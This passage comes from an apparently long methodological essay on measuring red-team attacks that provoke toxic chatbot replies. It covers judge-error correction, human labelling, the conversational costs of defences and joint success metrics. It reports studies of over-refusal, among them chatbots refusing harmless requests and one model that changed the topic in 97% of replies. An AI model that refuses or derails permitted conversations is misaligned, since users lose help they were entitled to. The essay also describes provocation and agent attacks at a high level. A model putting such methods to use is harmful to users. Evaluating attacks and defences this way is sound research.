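With a measured rate of 4.74%, this gives (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ (0.9 − 0.03), or 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which statisticians proposed in 1978, to language-model judges. They estimate the two error rates from replies labelled by both people and the judge, and provide an interval that includes the uncertainty from those labels. In simulations with 1,000 judged replies and 200 labelled ones, for most true rates, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

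The correction requires the judge's true positive rate to be higher than its false positive rate, and it becomes unstable when the two are close. If a judge flags 50% of toxic replies and 30% of harmless ones, the formula divides by 0.2, which multiplies any error in the measured rate by five.

When toxicity is rare, the corrected rate can be very uncertain even with a good judge. If the tester estimates the FPR from 200 harmless replies and the judge flags six, the estimate is 3%, with a Wilson interval from 1.4% to 6.4%. A measured toxicity rate of 4.74% then corrects to 3.8% at the lower end of that interval and to an impossible negative rate at the upper end. The data are therefore compatible with no toxicity at all, and the tester should report that instead of a precise-looking 2%.

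The correction is also wrong if the error rates come from a different kind of reply. In the example with strange messages, a tester who corrected the 7.7% using the old FPR of 3% would get 5.4% instead of 2%. Researchers disagree about how far error rates carry over to other replies. Lee and colleagues point out that the formula still works when the labelled set has a different share of successes, if the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both sets. A tester could then label one set of replies and reuse it for many chatbots.

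In an example from Fiedler, a judge assessed whether two language models had answered biology exam questions correctly. The difference between the judge's TPR and FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected the comparison with error rates estimated from a single model, one result favoured the worse model with high confidence. This evidence comes from exam answers rather than insults, but chatbots also differ in style when they are rude, so it seems safer to label some replies from every chatbot and every attack. That requires much of the labelling that a shared set was meant to avoid.

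If people have to label replies anyway, their labels alone could be used to estimate the toxic-reply rate. Lee and colleagues compared this with using the same number of labels to correct a judge's estimate. For all seven judges they tested on one benchmark of human preferences, the labels alone gave a less variable estimate. By their formula, correcting the rate from the judge in the toxicity example with a random set of labels also gives about twice the variance of using the labels alone.

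### Combining a few human labels with many automatic verdicts

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the judge. People label a random sample of replies, and the judge scores all of them, including that sample. The tester then computes:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose that people find 2.5% of a sample toxic, and that the judge flags 6% of the sample but only 4.75% of all replies. The sample probably has more than its share of toxic replies, so the estimate should be lower than 2.5%. The correction subtracts the 1.25-point difference between the judge's two rates, multiplied by a weight λ that ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (the full difference). For this judge, the best λ is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 2.0%. A refinement called PPI++ estimates λ from the data.

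This method doesn't need separate estimates of TPR and FPR, but the labels do have to come from a random sample of the replies in question. How much they gain from the judge depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Arawjo gives this formula for the number of human labels that the combination is worth:

effective labels = labels ÷ [1 − r² × (1 − labels ÷ all replies)]

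Arawjo advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and doubts that a judge is worth using below 0.2. Judges save the least human work on the chatbots that are hardest to provoke, because r² falls when toxic replies are rare. Even a judge that catches 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones has an r² of only about 0.33 when 2% of replies are toxic. With 2,000 replies in total, 200 human labels then give about the same precision as 284 would without the judge. If 20% of replies were toxic, the same judge's r² would be about 0.75, and 200 labels would match about 608.

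Testers also need more labels when toxic replies are rare. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each condition, but if 2% of replies are toxic, a random sample of 30 would contain no toxic replies more than half the time. A tester would need several hundred labels to learn much about the toxic replies the judge misses.

The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to a false finding of a difference in about 37% of comparisons between equally good systems, instead of the intended 5%. The simulated judge was biased in favour of one system, and kappa doesn't show which system benefits from the errors. Arawjo also warns against adjusting a judge's instructions after looking at the labelled sample, because the sample will then make the judge seem more accurate than it is.

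A tester can use the judge's scores to choose which replies people label, rather than drawing them at random from all replies. In stratified labelling, the tester sorts replies into groups by score, has people label a random sample from each group, and averages the groups' toxic-reply rates, weighting each by the group's share of all replies.

The table shows how much this could help in a test of 2,000 conversations, with one judged reply each, a true rate of 2%, an FPR of 3% and a budget for 200 labels. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, so lower is better.

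| How the tester uses 200 labels | Judge catches 90% of toxic replies | Judge catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, judge ignored | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random sample, corrected with the best λ | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Flagged and passed replies in proportion | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Every flagged reply, and the rest from passed ones | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Having people label every flagged reply more than halves the error if the judge is good. If the judge misses half of the toxic replies, most of that benefit disappears, because the missed replies are among those it passed, and people read too few of these. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged replies and multiplied the success rate by the share that people confirmed. This method leaves out the toxic replies that the judge missed, so in the example with a 2% true rate it would give 1.8%, or 1% if the judge missed half.

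Liu, Zou and colleagues (*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, 2026) tested these choices on collections that people had already labelled in full, revealing only the labels for items each method selected. They recommend starting with labels in proportion to the size of each score group. After they sorted items into ten groups, also correcting the estimate with the scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Grouping and correction use much of the same information, which is also why the middle rows of the table are nearly identical.

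Unequal numbers of labels helped more in some of their datasets, but increased the error where people disagreed with the judge's confident scores. Their data concern preferences between answers and whether sources support a claim. Neither outcome is as rare as toxicity often is, so reading extra flagged replies may help more in a toxicity test than their results suggest.

Liu and colleagues also tried using a first batch of labels to decide how to divide the rest among the groups. A cautious version improved the estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but for only one of eight tests on preferences. For the question-answering systems, its ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate only 88% to 94% of the time. Fixing the number of labels for each group in advance is safer unless the tester has a large budget and a statistician.

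The weights are always essential. If people read all 95 flagged replies and 105 of the passed ones, they might find 36 toxic replies in 200. That is 18% of what they read, but the estimate for the chatbot is 36 out of 2,000, or 1.8%, plus an allowance for toxic replies among the 1,800 that nobody read.

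## What does a defence cost in conversational quality?

Any defence against toxic replies needs testing on both toxicity and conversational quality, because a chatbot that changed the subject at every turn would never insult anyone, but people would soon stop talking to it.

### Four kinds of defence

Many defences start with a filter, a classifier that checks the user's message, the chatbot's draft reply or both. Suppose the attacker in the sourdough conversation has made the bitter remark about the neighbours, and the chatbot has drafted an insult. The developer has several options:

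- **Canned reply:** the chatbot sends a fixed sentence, such as an apology for not knowing what to say.
- **Change of topic:** the chatbot proposes a random new subject, perhaps lighthouses.
- **Rewritten reply:** the chatbot tries again to answer the same message, and might sympathise and return to the starter.
- **Safer training:** the developer changes the model itself, so that it drafts fewer insults and needs no filter.

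Canned replies and changes of topic are almost certain to pass a toxicity test because the developer wrote them to be harmless.

### Safety under attack and quality in ordinary chat

In 2020 Xu and colleagues compared many defences on a version of BlenderBot. To measure safety, they had each defended chatbot write the next reply in 180 conversations where people had tried to provoke various chatbots. Three people judged each reply.

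The researchers measured quality in separate conversations, in which people chatted normally with each chatbot. Raters then used ACUTE-Eval to choose whether they would rather have a long conversation with the defended or the undefended chatbot. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant preference.

| Defence | Acceptable replies under attack | Raters preferring the defended chatbot | Changes of topic in ordinary chat |
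|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Safety filter | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Safety filter trained on adversarial dialogue | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Filter for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37%* | 8.0% |
| Safety filter and topic filter | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Existing model trained further to change the topic | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| New model trained from the start to change the topic | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |
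| Existing model trained further to give a canned reply | – | 40%* | – |

The researchers recommend the filter trained on their Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection. It raised the number of acceptable replies from 99 to 170 out of 180, and cut the number that raters thought most people would consider unsafe from 22 to 1. Raters preferred the undefended chatbot by 53% to 47%, but the difference was not significant.

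However, this filter changed the topic in only 0.3% of replies in ordinary chat. If each conversation had seven chatbot replies, about one in 50 conversations would contain a change of topic. Raters were therefore nearly always comparing two conversations in which the filter had done nothing. The result is good evidence that the filter rarely disturbs ordinary users, but it provides almost no evidence about how people feel when the filter does act.

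The filter must have acted far more often under attack. It replaces a reply only when it finds a problem, so it must have replaced at least 71 of the 180 replies to produce 71 more acceptable ones, ignoring any inconsistency between raters. Nobody rated how relevant or engaging those replacements were, so the trade-off between safety and quality in attacked conversations was not measured.

The engagingness test was also too coarse to detect a small loss. A 40% to 60% split was significant, but a 45% to 55% split was not. The topic filter changed the subject in 8.0% of replies both with and without the safety filter, yet raters' preference for the defended chatbot was 37% in one case and 50% in the other. The researchers could not explain the difference.

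They suggested that the canned reply scored worse than the change of topic because a new topic is an interesting way to start a conversation. But the models trained to change the topic almost never did so in the chats that raters read. These ratings therefore can't show that changing the topic is better than giving a canned reply, though the canned reply may well be dull.

### A chatbot that almost always changed the subject

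A single measure can be badly misleading, as it is for the model trained from the start to change the topic. When this model replied to Reddit discussions, a classifier flagged only 0.1% of its replies, compared with 10.0% of the undefended chatbot's. But 97.2% of the model's replies were templated changes of topic. Most of these were probably unnecessary, since the same classifier flagged only 16.5% of the replies people had written in these discussions.

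The quality scores did not show this. In friendly conversations the model changed the topic only 0.4% of the time, and its replies overlapped with human ones almost as much as the undefended chatbot's did (0.173 against 0.182 on a scale from 0 to 1). Someone who read only the toxicity score from Reddit and the quality score from friendly chat would think the defence barely harmed conversational quality.

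The model was still not very safe, as 31.7% of its replies were unacceptable under deliberate attack. It may have learned to change the topic when a text resembled a Reddit post, and conversations in which people attack a chatbot read differently from Reddit posts.

The trade-off also depends on how often users provoke the chatbot. Suppose a filter has the same error rates as the judge in the earlier example, catching 90% of toxic replies and wrongly flagging 3% of harmless ones. If 2% of draft replies are toxic, then in every 1,000 replies the filter stops 18 toxic ones and replaces about 29 harmless ones. If 20% are toxic, it stops 180 toxic replies and replaces only 24 harmless ones. Someone who tested the filter only in provoked conversations would therefore see few needless interruptions for each toxic reply stopped, even though most interruptions in ordinary use would be needless.

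### Rating the defence in attacked conversations

Mehrabi and colleagues did measure quality with the defence active. They proposed rewriting the reply rather than changing the topic, which they objected to because it breaks the flow of the conversation. When Toxic-bert flags a reply, their program finds the word that made it toxic, then the word in the attack message that led the chatbot to use it. The program hides that second word and the chatbot answers again. If the new reply is still toxic, the program repeats the process.

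They compared this method with changing the topic and with hiding the trigger words the attacker had planted. They included the last only for comparison, since a real operator wouldn't know which words to hide. For each defence, three workers rated each of 27 conversations, which gave 243 sets of ratings in total.

The rewritten replies scored highest for relevance and fluency. Most of their relevance ratings were moderate or good, while replies that changed the topic scored poorly. These ratings are more direct evidence of lost conversational quality than the 2020 comparison, because raters saw what the chatbot said in place of the toxic reply.

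The fluency result is odd, though, because the change of topic was a fixed template in ordinary English and raters had little reason to score it below text from a small chatbot. They may have marked it down for not fitting the conversation, in which case their fluency scores partly measured relevance.

When Toxic-bert scored the replies, both rewriting and changing the topic removed every toxic reply, but this result is circular because Toxic-bert was also the filter. The human ratings are independent of the filter, but 27 conversations are too few to establish that a defence is safe. Even if none of the 27 replies were toxic, the 95% Wilson interval would include toxicity rates up to about 12%. When the researchers attacked the chatbot by hand, one round of rewriting reduced toxic replies by 70%.

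A larger test shows how much the choice of classifier matters. The researchers had GPT-2 continue the text openings in RealToxicityPrompts, with and without one round of rewriting. These are the reductions in the number of toxic continuations:

| Classifier that judged the text | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Toxic-bert, also used in the defence | 81% |
| Perspective API | 31% |
| Safety classifier | 23% |

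Part of this gap follows from the design. The defence rewrites a text only if Toxic-bert flags it, and Toxic-bert was the least sensitive of the three classifiers, so many texts that the other two classified as toxic would never have triggered a rewrite. Rewriting may still work well when it happens, but 81% greatly overstates the protection if either of the other classifiers is more accurate than Toxic-bert. Nobody rated the quality of the rewritten texts.

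### When the loss is argued but not measured

In 2022, Si and colleagues tested three defences against their own attack. Without a defence, 6.67% of exchanges with the large BlenderBot paired a non-toxic message with a toxic reply. A safety filter reduced this to 0.80%, close to the rate in friendly conversation. Further training on conversations that recover gracefully after an offensive remark reduced it to 2.77%. Switching to the medium BlenderBot, a smaller model trained to imitate the large one, reduced it to 3.27%.

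The filter was less effective on DialoGPT, where the rate fell from 8.27% to 2.93%.

Si and colleagues conclude that the filter causes "a significant loss in utility" and that the other two defences don't severely affect utility. They reason that people who send harmless messages no longer get a proper answer. This is plausible, but they didn't have anyone rate the conversations. Their filter replaces an unsafe reply with a marker and leaves the developer to decide what the user receives, so there was no finished reply to rate. A canned apology would affect conversational quality very differently from a good rewritten answer.

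The argument should also distinguish correct interventions from mistaken ones. Users lose very little when the filter blocks an insult, even if their message was innocent, but the loss is serious when it blocks a good reply. The researchers could have measured that loss by running the filter on replies to friendly messages and counting how many harmless ones it blocked.

The only quality figures they give are for the smaller model. Its perplexity on friendly conversation was 27.3, compared with 28.0 for the large one. This suggests similar fluency, but perplexity doesn't measure relevance.

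### How people respond to refusals now

Refusals are now a greater concern than canned replies and random changes of topic. Guey and colleagues found that some assistants also end abusive conversations. This prevents any later insult but abandons whatever the user had asked for.

Recent research measures what such behaviour costs, mostly when chatbots decline a request, so it is only indirect evidence about provoked toxicity.

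How a chatbot words a refusal affects how people rate it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people each rate eight replies to requests about subjects such as offensive language and privacy, and told them to imagine either a benign or a malicious motive. Flat refusals got the worst ratings. Refusals with an explanation or an offer of related information did somewhat better, and vague, general answers lowered ratings of positive qualities, such as helpfulness and satisfaction, less than half as much as flat refusals did. A random change of topic might do worse than the offers of related information, because those stayed close to what the person had asked.

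These ratings are an incomplete measure of quality. Participants preferred a full answer even when their imagined motive was malicious, so a developer who maximised satisfaction would end up helping people to be offensive. Nothing in the vague answers indicated that information was being withheld, either, and people may have liked them partly because they didn't notice the omission.

Satisfaction ratings can also be higher for mistakes than for refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies to factual questions. They were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, although they recognised that the wrong answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Satisfaction with unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding a reason raised this to 1.9 when 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, but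 only to 1.4 when 4 were, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

People were about as satisfied with the answers they did get, whether or not the chatbot sometimes refused. With two explained refusals, average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.21, compared with 3.38 for a chatbot that never refused. A defence that rarely acts may therefore barely change the score for a whole conversation, even if people strongly dislike the replies it affects, so testers should rate those replies separately.

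Ratings in an experiment don't show whether people leave. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied this with logs of real conversations from 15 models. Because replies are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a message and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users wrote again after a refusal and after an answer. The estimates were precise enough to use for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

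The largest loss was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For GPT-4.1 mini, a later model, the estimated loss was only 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.3. The models had different users, so this difference doesn't prove that newer refusals are less annoying. Writing again is an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, because some people do it only to retry the request. Kireyev suspects this happened in the one case where refusals seemed to make people substantially more likely to write again. The study also doesn't separate needless refusals from justified ones.

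The effect of a refusal can change as the conversation continues. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for the immediate effect and 4.07 for the long-term effect, both close to the neutral midpoint. The ratings are weak evidence of how helpful refusals are overall, because they are predictions about other people's conversations and most of the examples came from online complaints. Still, they suggest that a rater who judges only the refusal could miss part of its effect.

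*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) is the recent study that comes closest to a joint measurement, because it scores usefulness and harmfulness in the same conversations. It covers 14 models and 5,970 simulated conversations, each beginning with a request that looks harmful but has an innocent purpose. Usefulness is the share of items on a checklist of harmless information that the chatbot provides, and harmfulness is the score of its worst reply on a scale of 1 to 5.

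First replies provided between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information, depending on the model. When the user stated the innocent purpose at the start, they provided about 25% to 72%. The models could therefore have provided much of what they had left out. Most provided at least as much when the user explained the purpose later in the conversation.

Extra turns can raise both scores by themselves, since information from any reply counts and harmfulness depends on the worst one. The study deals with this by including conversations in which the user objects or rephrases the request but never explains. The results for GPT-5.4 show why this control is needed:

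| Conversation | Information provided | Harmfulness of worst reply |
|---|---|---|
| First reply only | 31.4% | 1.4 |
| Several turns, purpose not explained | 42.8% | 2.1 |
| Several turns, purpose explained | 65.4% | 2.7 |

The explained conversations look 34 points more useful and 1.3 points more harmful than the first reply alone. The control conversations account for 11 points of the rise in usefulness and about half of the rise in harmfulness, so the explanation added roughly 23 points of usefulness and 0.6 points of harmfulness.

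The researchers also conclude that refusing at the start brings no lasting safety advantage, because conversations reach similar levels of harmfulness however cautiously the model begins. But the models weren't equally safe after users explained themselves, with average harmfulness ranging from 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 3.9 for several others.

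## How should attack success and quality be combined in one evaluation?

A tester who measures toxicity and quality in the same conversations has to turn two judgments per conversation into an overall result. The usual method is to average each measure separately, but this can lead the tester to choose the wrong attack.

### Two attacks, five ways to compare them

Suppose a tester tries two attacks on a chatbot in 200 conversations each. People rate every attack message from 1 to 5 for fluency and relevance, and a message meets the quality minimum if both ratings are at least 4.

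| Outcome | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic reply, message passes | 12 | 32 |
| Toxic reply, message fails | 48 | 8 |
| No toxic reply, message passes | 128 | 108 |
| No toxic reply, message fails | 12 | 52 |

Suppose two attacks are each tried in 200 conversations. Attack A draws toxic replies in 60 of them (30%) and attack B in 40 (20%), and 70% of each attack's messages pass the quality ratings. On these separate averages, A is more effective than B and reads just as naturally. But most of A's toxic replies came after messages that failed the quality ratings. The joint success rate, which is the share of conversations where the reply is toxic and the message also passes, is 6% for A and 16% for B.

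| Method | Attack A | Attack B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averages | 30% success, 70% pass | 20% success, 70% pass | A |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 50 | 45 | A |
| Success among messages that pass | 8.6% | 22.9% | B |
| Plot of the two averages | undominated | dominated by A | A |
| Joint success rate | 6% | 16% | B |

As in the 2022 study, the averages don't determine the joint rate. For attack A, it could be anything from 0% to 30%.

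Researchers who study style transfer, the rewriting of a text in another style, have faced this problem. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, built a deliberately useless system that either copied its input or returned a random sentence in the target style. The copies kept the meaning and the random sentences had the right style, so its average scores looked respectable. When they combined the averages for style, meaning and fluency, the useless system scored 58.9, ahead of two real systems at 58.7 and 58.5. When they combined the three scores for each sentence before averaging, it scored 7.3 and the real systems scored 20.0 and 18.6. Only 3 of the 23 papers they surveyed had combined scores sentence by sentence.

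Separate measures are still in use. *OpenRT* (2026), a red-teaming toolkit, reports success, cost, perplexity and variety as four metrics.

Multiplying the two scores within each conversation before averaging solves the problem. If each verdict is 1 or 0, the product is 1 only when the reply is toxic and the message passes, so the average product is the joint success rate. A weighted sum doesn't solve the problem, because Attack A has the higher success rate and the same pass rate, and therefore scores higher whenever success has any weight. Summing within each conversation first makes no difference, because the average of the sums equals the sum of the averages.

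When one attack has higher success and another has higher quality, their ranking depends on the weights. A third attack with 10% success and a 90% pass rate would beat B unless success had more than two thirds of the weight. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019) adds that such scores have different ranges, so even equal weights are not neutral.

Testers can plot success against quality to avoid choosing weights for them. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one, and the tester marks the attacks that no other attack dominates. This is a convenient way to present ten attacks, but a plot of averages has the same flaw as the averages themselves, and B would appear dominated here.

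Hardy and colleagues published a plot of this kind. They trained attackers with different weights on perplexity and found that a stronger emphasis on success led to less probable messages. Yet when they grouped individual messages by perplexity, the more probable ones succeeded more often, both for their own attack and for every method they compared it with. The averages alone suggest a trade-off between success and fluency, so a tester needs the results for each message to notice that the two may go together.

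### Minimum quality and joint success

Requiring every attack message to meet a minimum quality standard can drastically lower the measured success rate. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied attacks that replace words with synonyms so that a classifier mislabels a text. They tightened the automatic limits on changes of meaning until people generally agreed that the altered texts kept their meaning, and added a grammar checker. Success rates on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

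They also found that one attack had a higher published success rate than another only because its limits were looser. When both attacks had the same loose limits, the supposedly weaker one succeeded more often, at 95.0% versus 91.1%. Under the same strict limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 texts. The supposedly weaker attack also needed more than 40 times as many queries, so equal limits alone didn't make the comparison fair.

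A minimum quality standard can mislead if the tester discards the messages that fail it. Suppose an attack produces 5 acceptable messages in 200 conversations, and 4 of them succeed. Its success rate is 80% among acceptable messages, but its joint success rate, which is calculated over all 200 conversations, is 2%.

It can also be cheap to estimate, because people need to rate only the successful attacks:

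joint success rate = attack success rate × share of successful attacks that pass the minimum

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, used this approach for synonym attacks and called the result the "real" attack success rate. Five people judged whether 100 successful alterations from each attack kept the original meaning. On a set of offensive tweets, one version of an attack had a higher ordinary success rate than another (75.4% against 68.3%) but a lower real rate (20.4% against 30.7%). The raters were told to ignore typos and grammar, so the real rate reflects meaning and not fluency. Rating only successes also gives no information about the quality of the other messages.

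A low joint rate doesn't show whether an attack rarely works or often works with messages that read badly. Evaluations should therefore report the ordinary success rate too, as *SIR* (2026) does. It tests attacks on AI agents that operate a computer for a user, and counts a joint success when the attacker gets what they want and the agent also finishes the user's task. One attack had an ordinary success rate of 60% and a joint rate of 54% on Claude Opus 4.6, while both rates were 24% on Claude Opus 4.8. *SIR* also notes that attacks which ruin the user's task are still harmful, and the same is true of clumsy messages that provoke toxic replies.

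### Choosing the minimum

The joint rate also depends on where the tester draws the line. Here are the joint success rates for the same 200 conversations per attack at each possible minimum:

| Both ratings at least | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no minimum) | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 22% | 19% |
| 3 | 13% | 18% |
| 4 | 6% | 16% |
| 5 | 4% | 3% |

Attack A leads at the two loosest settings and B at the next two. At the strictest, only 8 and 6 conversations remain, which is too few to rank the attacks. A tester who chose the minimum after seeing this table could make either attack the winner.

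Published studies offer no standard minimum score. Morris and colleagues suggest an average of at least 4 on a five-point scale, so raters must agree, on average, that the text keeps its meaning. Herel and colleagues used the midpoint of a four-point scale, which is more lenient.

I would base the minimum quality rating on how people rate ordinary messages. In a small pilot, people rate messages that contain no attack, and the tester picks the highest minimum that at least 90% of those messages meet. If ordinary messages often fell below the minimum, falling below it would be poor evidence that a message looks like an attack. The tester should write the minimum down before the main study, use it for the headline result, and also publish the rates at every other minimum. If a neighbouring minimum would change the winner, the report should say so next to the headline result.

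### The quality of what?

The minimum in this example applies to the attack message. A tester could also rate the chatbot's reply or the whole conversation, but those ratings would measure different things.

The attack message's fluency and relevance indicate whether an ordinary user might send it and whether a filter might catch it. The quality of the reply helps to distinguish coherent insults from random slurs. Coherence across the whole conversation indicates how much the attack disrupted it, but the toxic reply can itself lower that score, so requiring a minimum score could disqualify an attack because it worked. It is safer to base the joint success rate on the quality of the attack message, rated by people who haven't seen the reply, and to report reply quality and overall coherence separately.

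Averaging over a conversation can also hide a bad turn. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026), a study of attacks delivered through images, graded the chatbot's ordinary replies in conversations where the attack succeeded. About one in seven of these conversations had at least one ordinary reply graded zero. The lowest grade reveals such turns, but it can fall and never rise as a conversation gets longer, so it is comparable only between conversations of equal length.

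### Showing that an attack preserves quality

Researchers often say that their attack leaves quality intact. Mehrabi and colleagues (2022) wrote this about fluency and coherence, but their raters saw no conversations without an attack. Hardy and colleagues report "almost no change to perplexity", but perplexity was nearly twice as high as with an untrained attacker. *SentAttack* (2026), which is about attacks on search systems, reports coherence scores of 0.81 for altered documents and 0.82 for natural ones, and calls the difference marginal. That may well be right, but it depends on how large a difference would matter.

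To say that an attack preserves quality is to claim that it causes no meaningful loss compared with control conversations. This is a non-inferiority claim, and it requires a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The tester sets the margin before seeing the data and then computes:

quality loss = average rating of control messages − average rating of attack messages

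The claim holds if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss is below the margin. A statistical test that finds no significant difference does not establish it, because a small study may be unable to detect a large loss. Suppose the margin is 0.25 points on a five-point scale and two studies both find a loss of 0.15:

| Pairs of messages | 95% interval for the loss | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
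|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | −0.15 to 0.45 | No | Not shown |
| 600 | 0.07 to 0.23 | Yes | Yes |

The small study finds no significant difference, but the true loss could still be almost twice the margin. The large study detects a real loss and shows that it is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports a result like the large study's. Four models had detectable differences in score between the two languages, but these were at most 4.8 percentage points, well within the margin of 10.

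In the related field of model compression, Singh's *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

Choosing a margin always takes some judgment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing it on something concrete, such as a known level of noise, rather than a round number. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) chose 0.25 points on a five-point scale, which is stricter than the 0.44 allowed by the common rule of half a standard deviation. A margin chosen after the results have been inspected gives much weaker evidence. *PRISM* (2026) added its margin this way and properly labels that analysis exploratory. Another option is to report the tightest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight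 Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the larger study above, that would be about 0.23.

The number of pairs needed for 80% power is roughly:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × SD ÷ (margin − true loss)]²

SD is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If SD is 1 point and the attack causes no loss, a margin of 0.25 requires about 125 pairs. If the true loss is 0.15, the same margin requires about 780. For pass-or-fail ratings, Singh shows that the number of pairs required depends on how often the two members of a pair get different verdicts. If 20% of pairs differ and there is no true loss, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 630 pairs.

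Even a sound claim about average quality may not hold for the messages that succeeded. Attacks A and B have the same share of messages that meet the quality minimum, but 80% of A's successful messages fall below it, compared with 20% of B's.

### A full protocol

A larger study of the same two attacks could test whether B provokes toxic replies with ordinary-sounding messages more often than A does. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining such a claim by what counts as success, the attacker's goals, and the conditions the attacker works under. Here the claim covers one chatbot version, identified by date, toxicity under a written policy, friendly conversations about everyday subjects, and one attempt per conversation. Before collecting data, the tester records these choices along with the judge's threshold, a quality minimum of 4, a margin of 5 percentage points for the loss in messages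 that pass, and the planned analysis.

The tester then gathers 800 four-turn conversation histories, each from a different opening, and removes any that are already hostile. Both attacks write a new message for every history, so the results don't cluster around reused messages. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* has to treat its 20 images, rather than its conversations, as independent. That study also used the same conversations to choose the best of three attack versions and to evaluate it, so it describes its rates as a best case. To avoid this, the tester adjusts both attacks on a separate set of histories.

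Each of the 800 histories gets three continuations: one with attack A, one with attack B and one with an ordinary message on the same subject as a control. The chatbot replies once to each under identical settings, giving 2,400 replies. Distinguishing a joint success rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 680 histories per attack. The other 120 allow for the extra uncertainty from having people read only a sample of the replies.

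An automatic toxicity judge scores all 2,400 replies, and a language model answers yes or no to whether each attack or control message is natural and relevant. The tester has to check both against human ratings. In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026), two people and an automatic judge assessed whether 100 simulated conversations were natural. The judge agreed with one person at a kappa of 0.97 and with the other at 0.73, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.77. Checking the judge against only one person would have given a misleading estimate of how well it agrees with people.

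The toxicity judge must also be one that neither attack used. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) did this by training its attacker with one classifier and measuring success with GPT-4o, which agreed with three experts at a kappa of 0.75 on 132 replies. Those replies came from only 30 dialogues, so the check is weaker than it looks. Wan and colleagues advise reporting results from more than one judge, so our tester runs a second judge to see whether the ranking holds.

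People then read a stratified sample of histories. They read all three versions of the 400 histories where the judge flags at least one of the three replies, plus a random fifth (80) of the other 400 histories. One group rates the attack and control messages without seeing the replies, and a second group judges the replies for toxicity. No individual reads two versions of the same history or knows which attack produced a message.

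The estimates use human verdicts, weighted for sampling, instead of the judge's. For attack A, people find 230 toxic replies in the 400 flagged histories and 2 in the sample of 80. Each sampled history counts as five, so the estimate is 230 + 10 = 240 toxic replies, or 30%. The attack message passes the minimum in 43 of the 230 cases and in 1 of the 2, so an estimated 43 + 5 = 48 histories, or 6%, meet both conditions.

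To measure what the attack added, the tester subtracts the number of toxic control replies in histories where the attack message passes, since about that many replies would probably have been toxic without the attack. For the published intervals, the tester bootstraps whole histories, drawing separately from the flagged and unflagged groups. The intervals below are simpler approximations that treat the versions as independent.

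| Measure (95% interval) | Attack A | Attack B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-reply rate | 30% (26 to 34) | 20% (17 to 23) | 5% (3 to 7) |
| Excess toxic-reply rate, in points | 25 (21 to 29) | 15 (11 to 19) | – |
| Messages that pass the minimum | 70% (66 to 74) | 70% (65 to 75) | 92% (89 to 95) |
| Joint success rate | 6% (4 to 8) | 16% (13 to 19) | – |
| Toxic control replies where the attack message passes | 4% | 3.5% | – |
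| Excess joint success rate, in points | 2 (−0.6 to 4.6) | 12.5 (9 to 16) | – |

The results support the claim, since B's joint success rate is 10 points higher than A's, with an interval of about 6 to 14. Attack A provokes the most toxic replies overall, but the study does not show that its ordinary-sounding messages provoke more than normal conversation would. Neither attack preserves quality, as both reduce the share of messages that pass by about 22 points, far more than the 5-point margin.

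### What to publish and what to withhold

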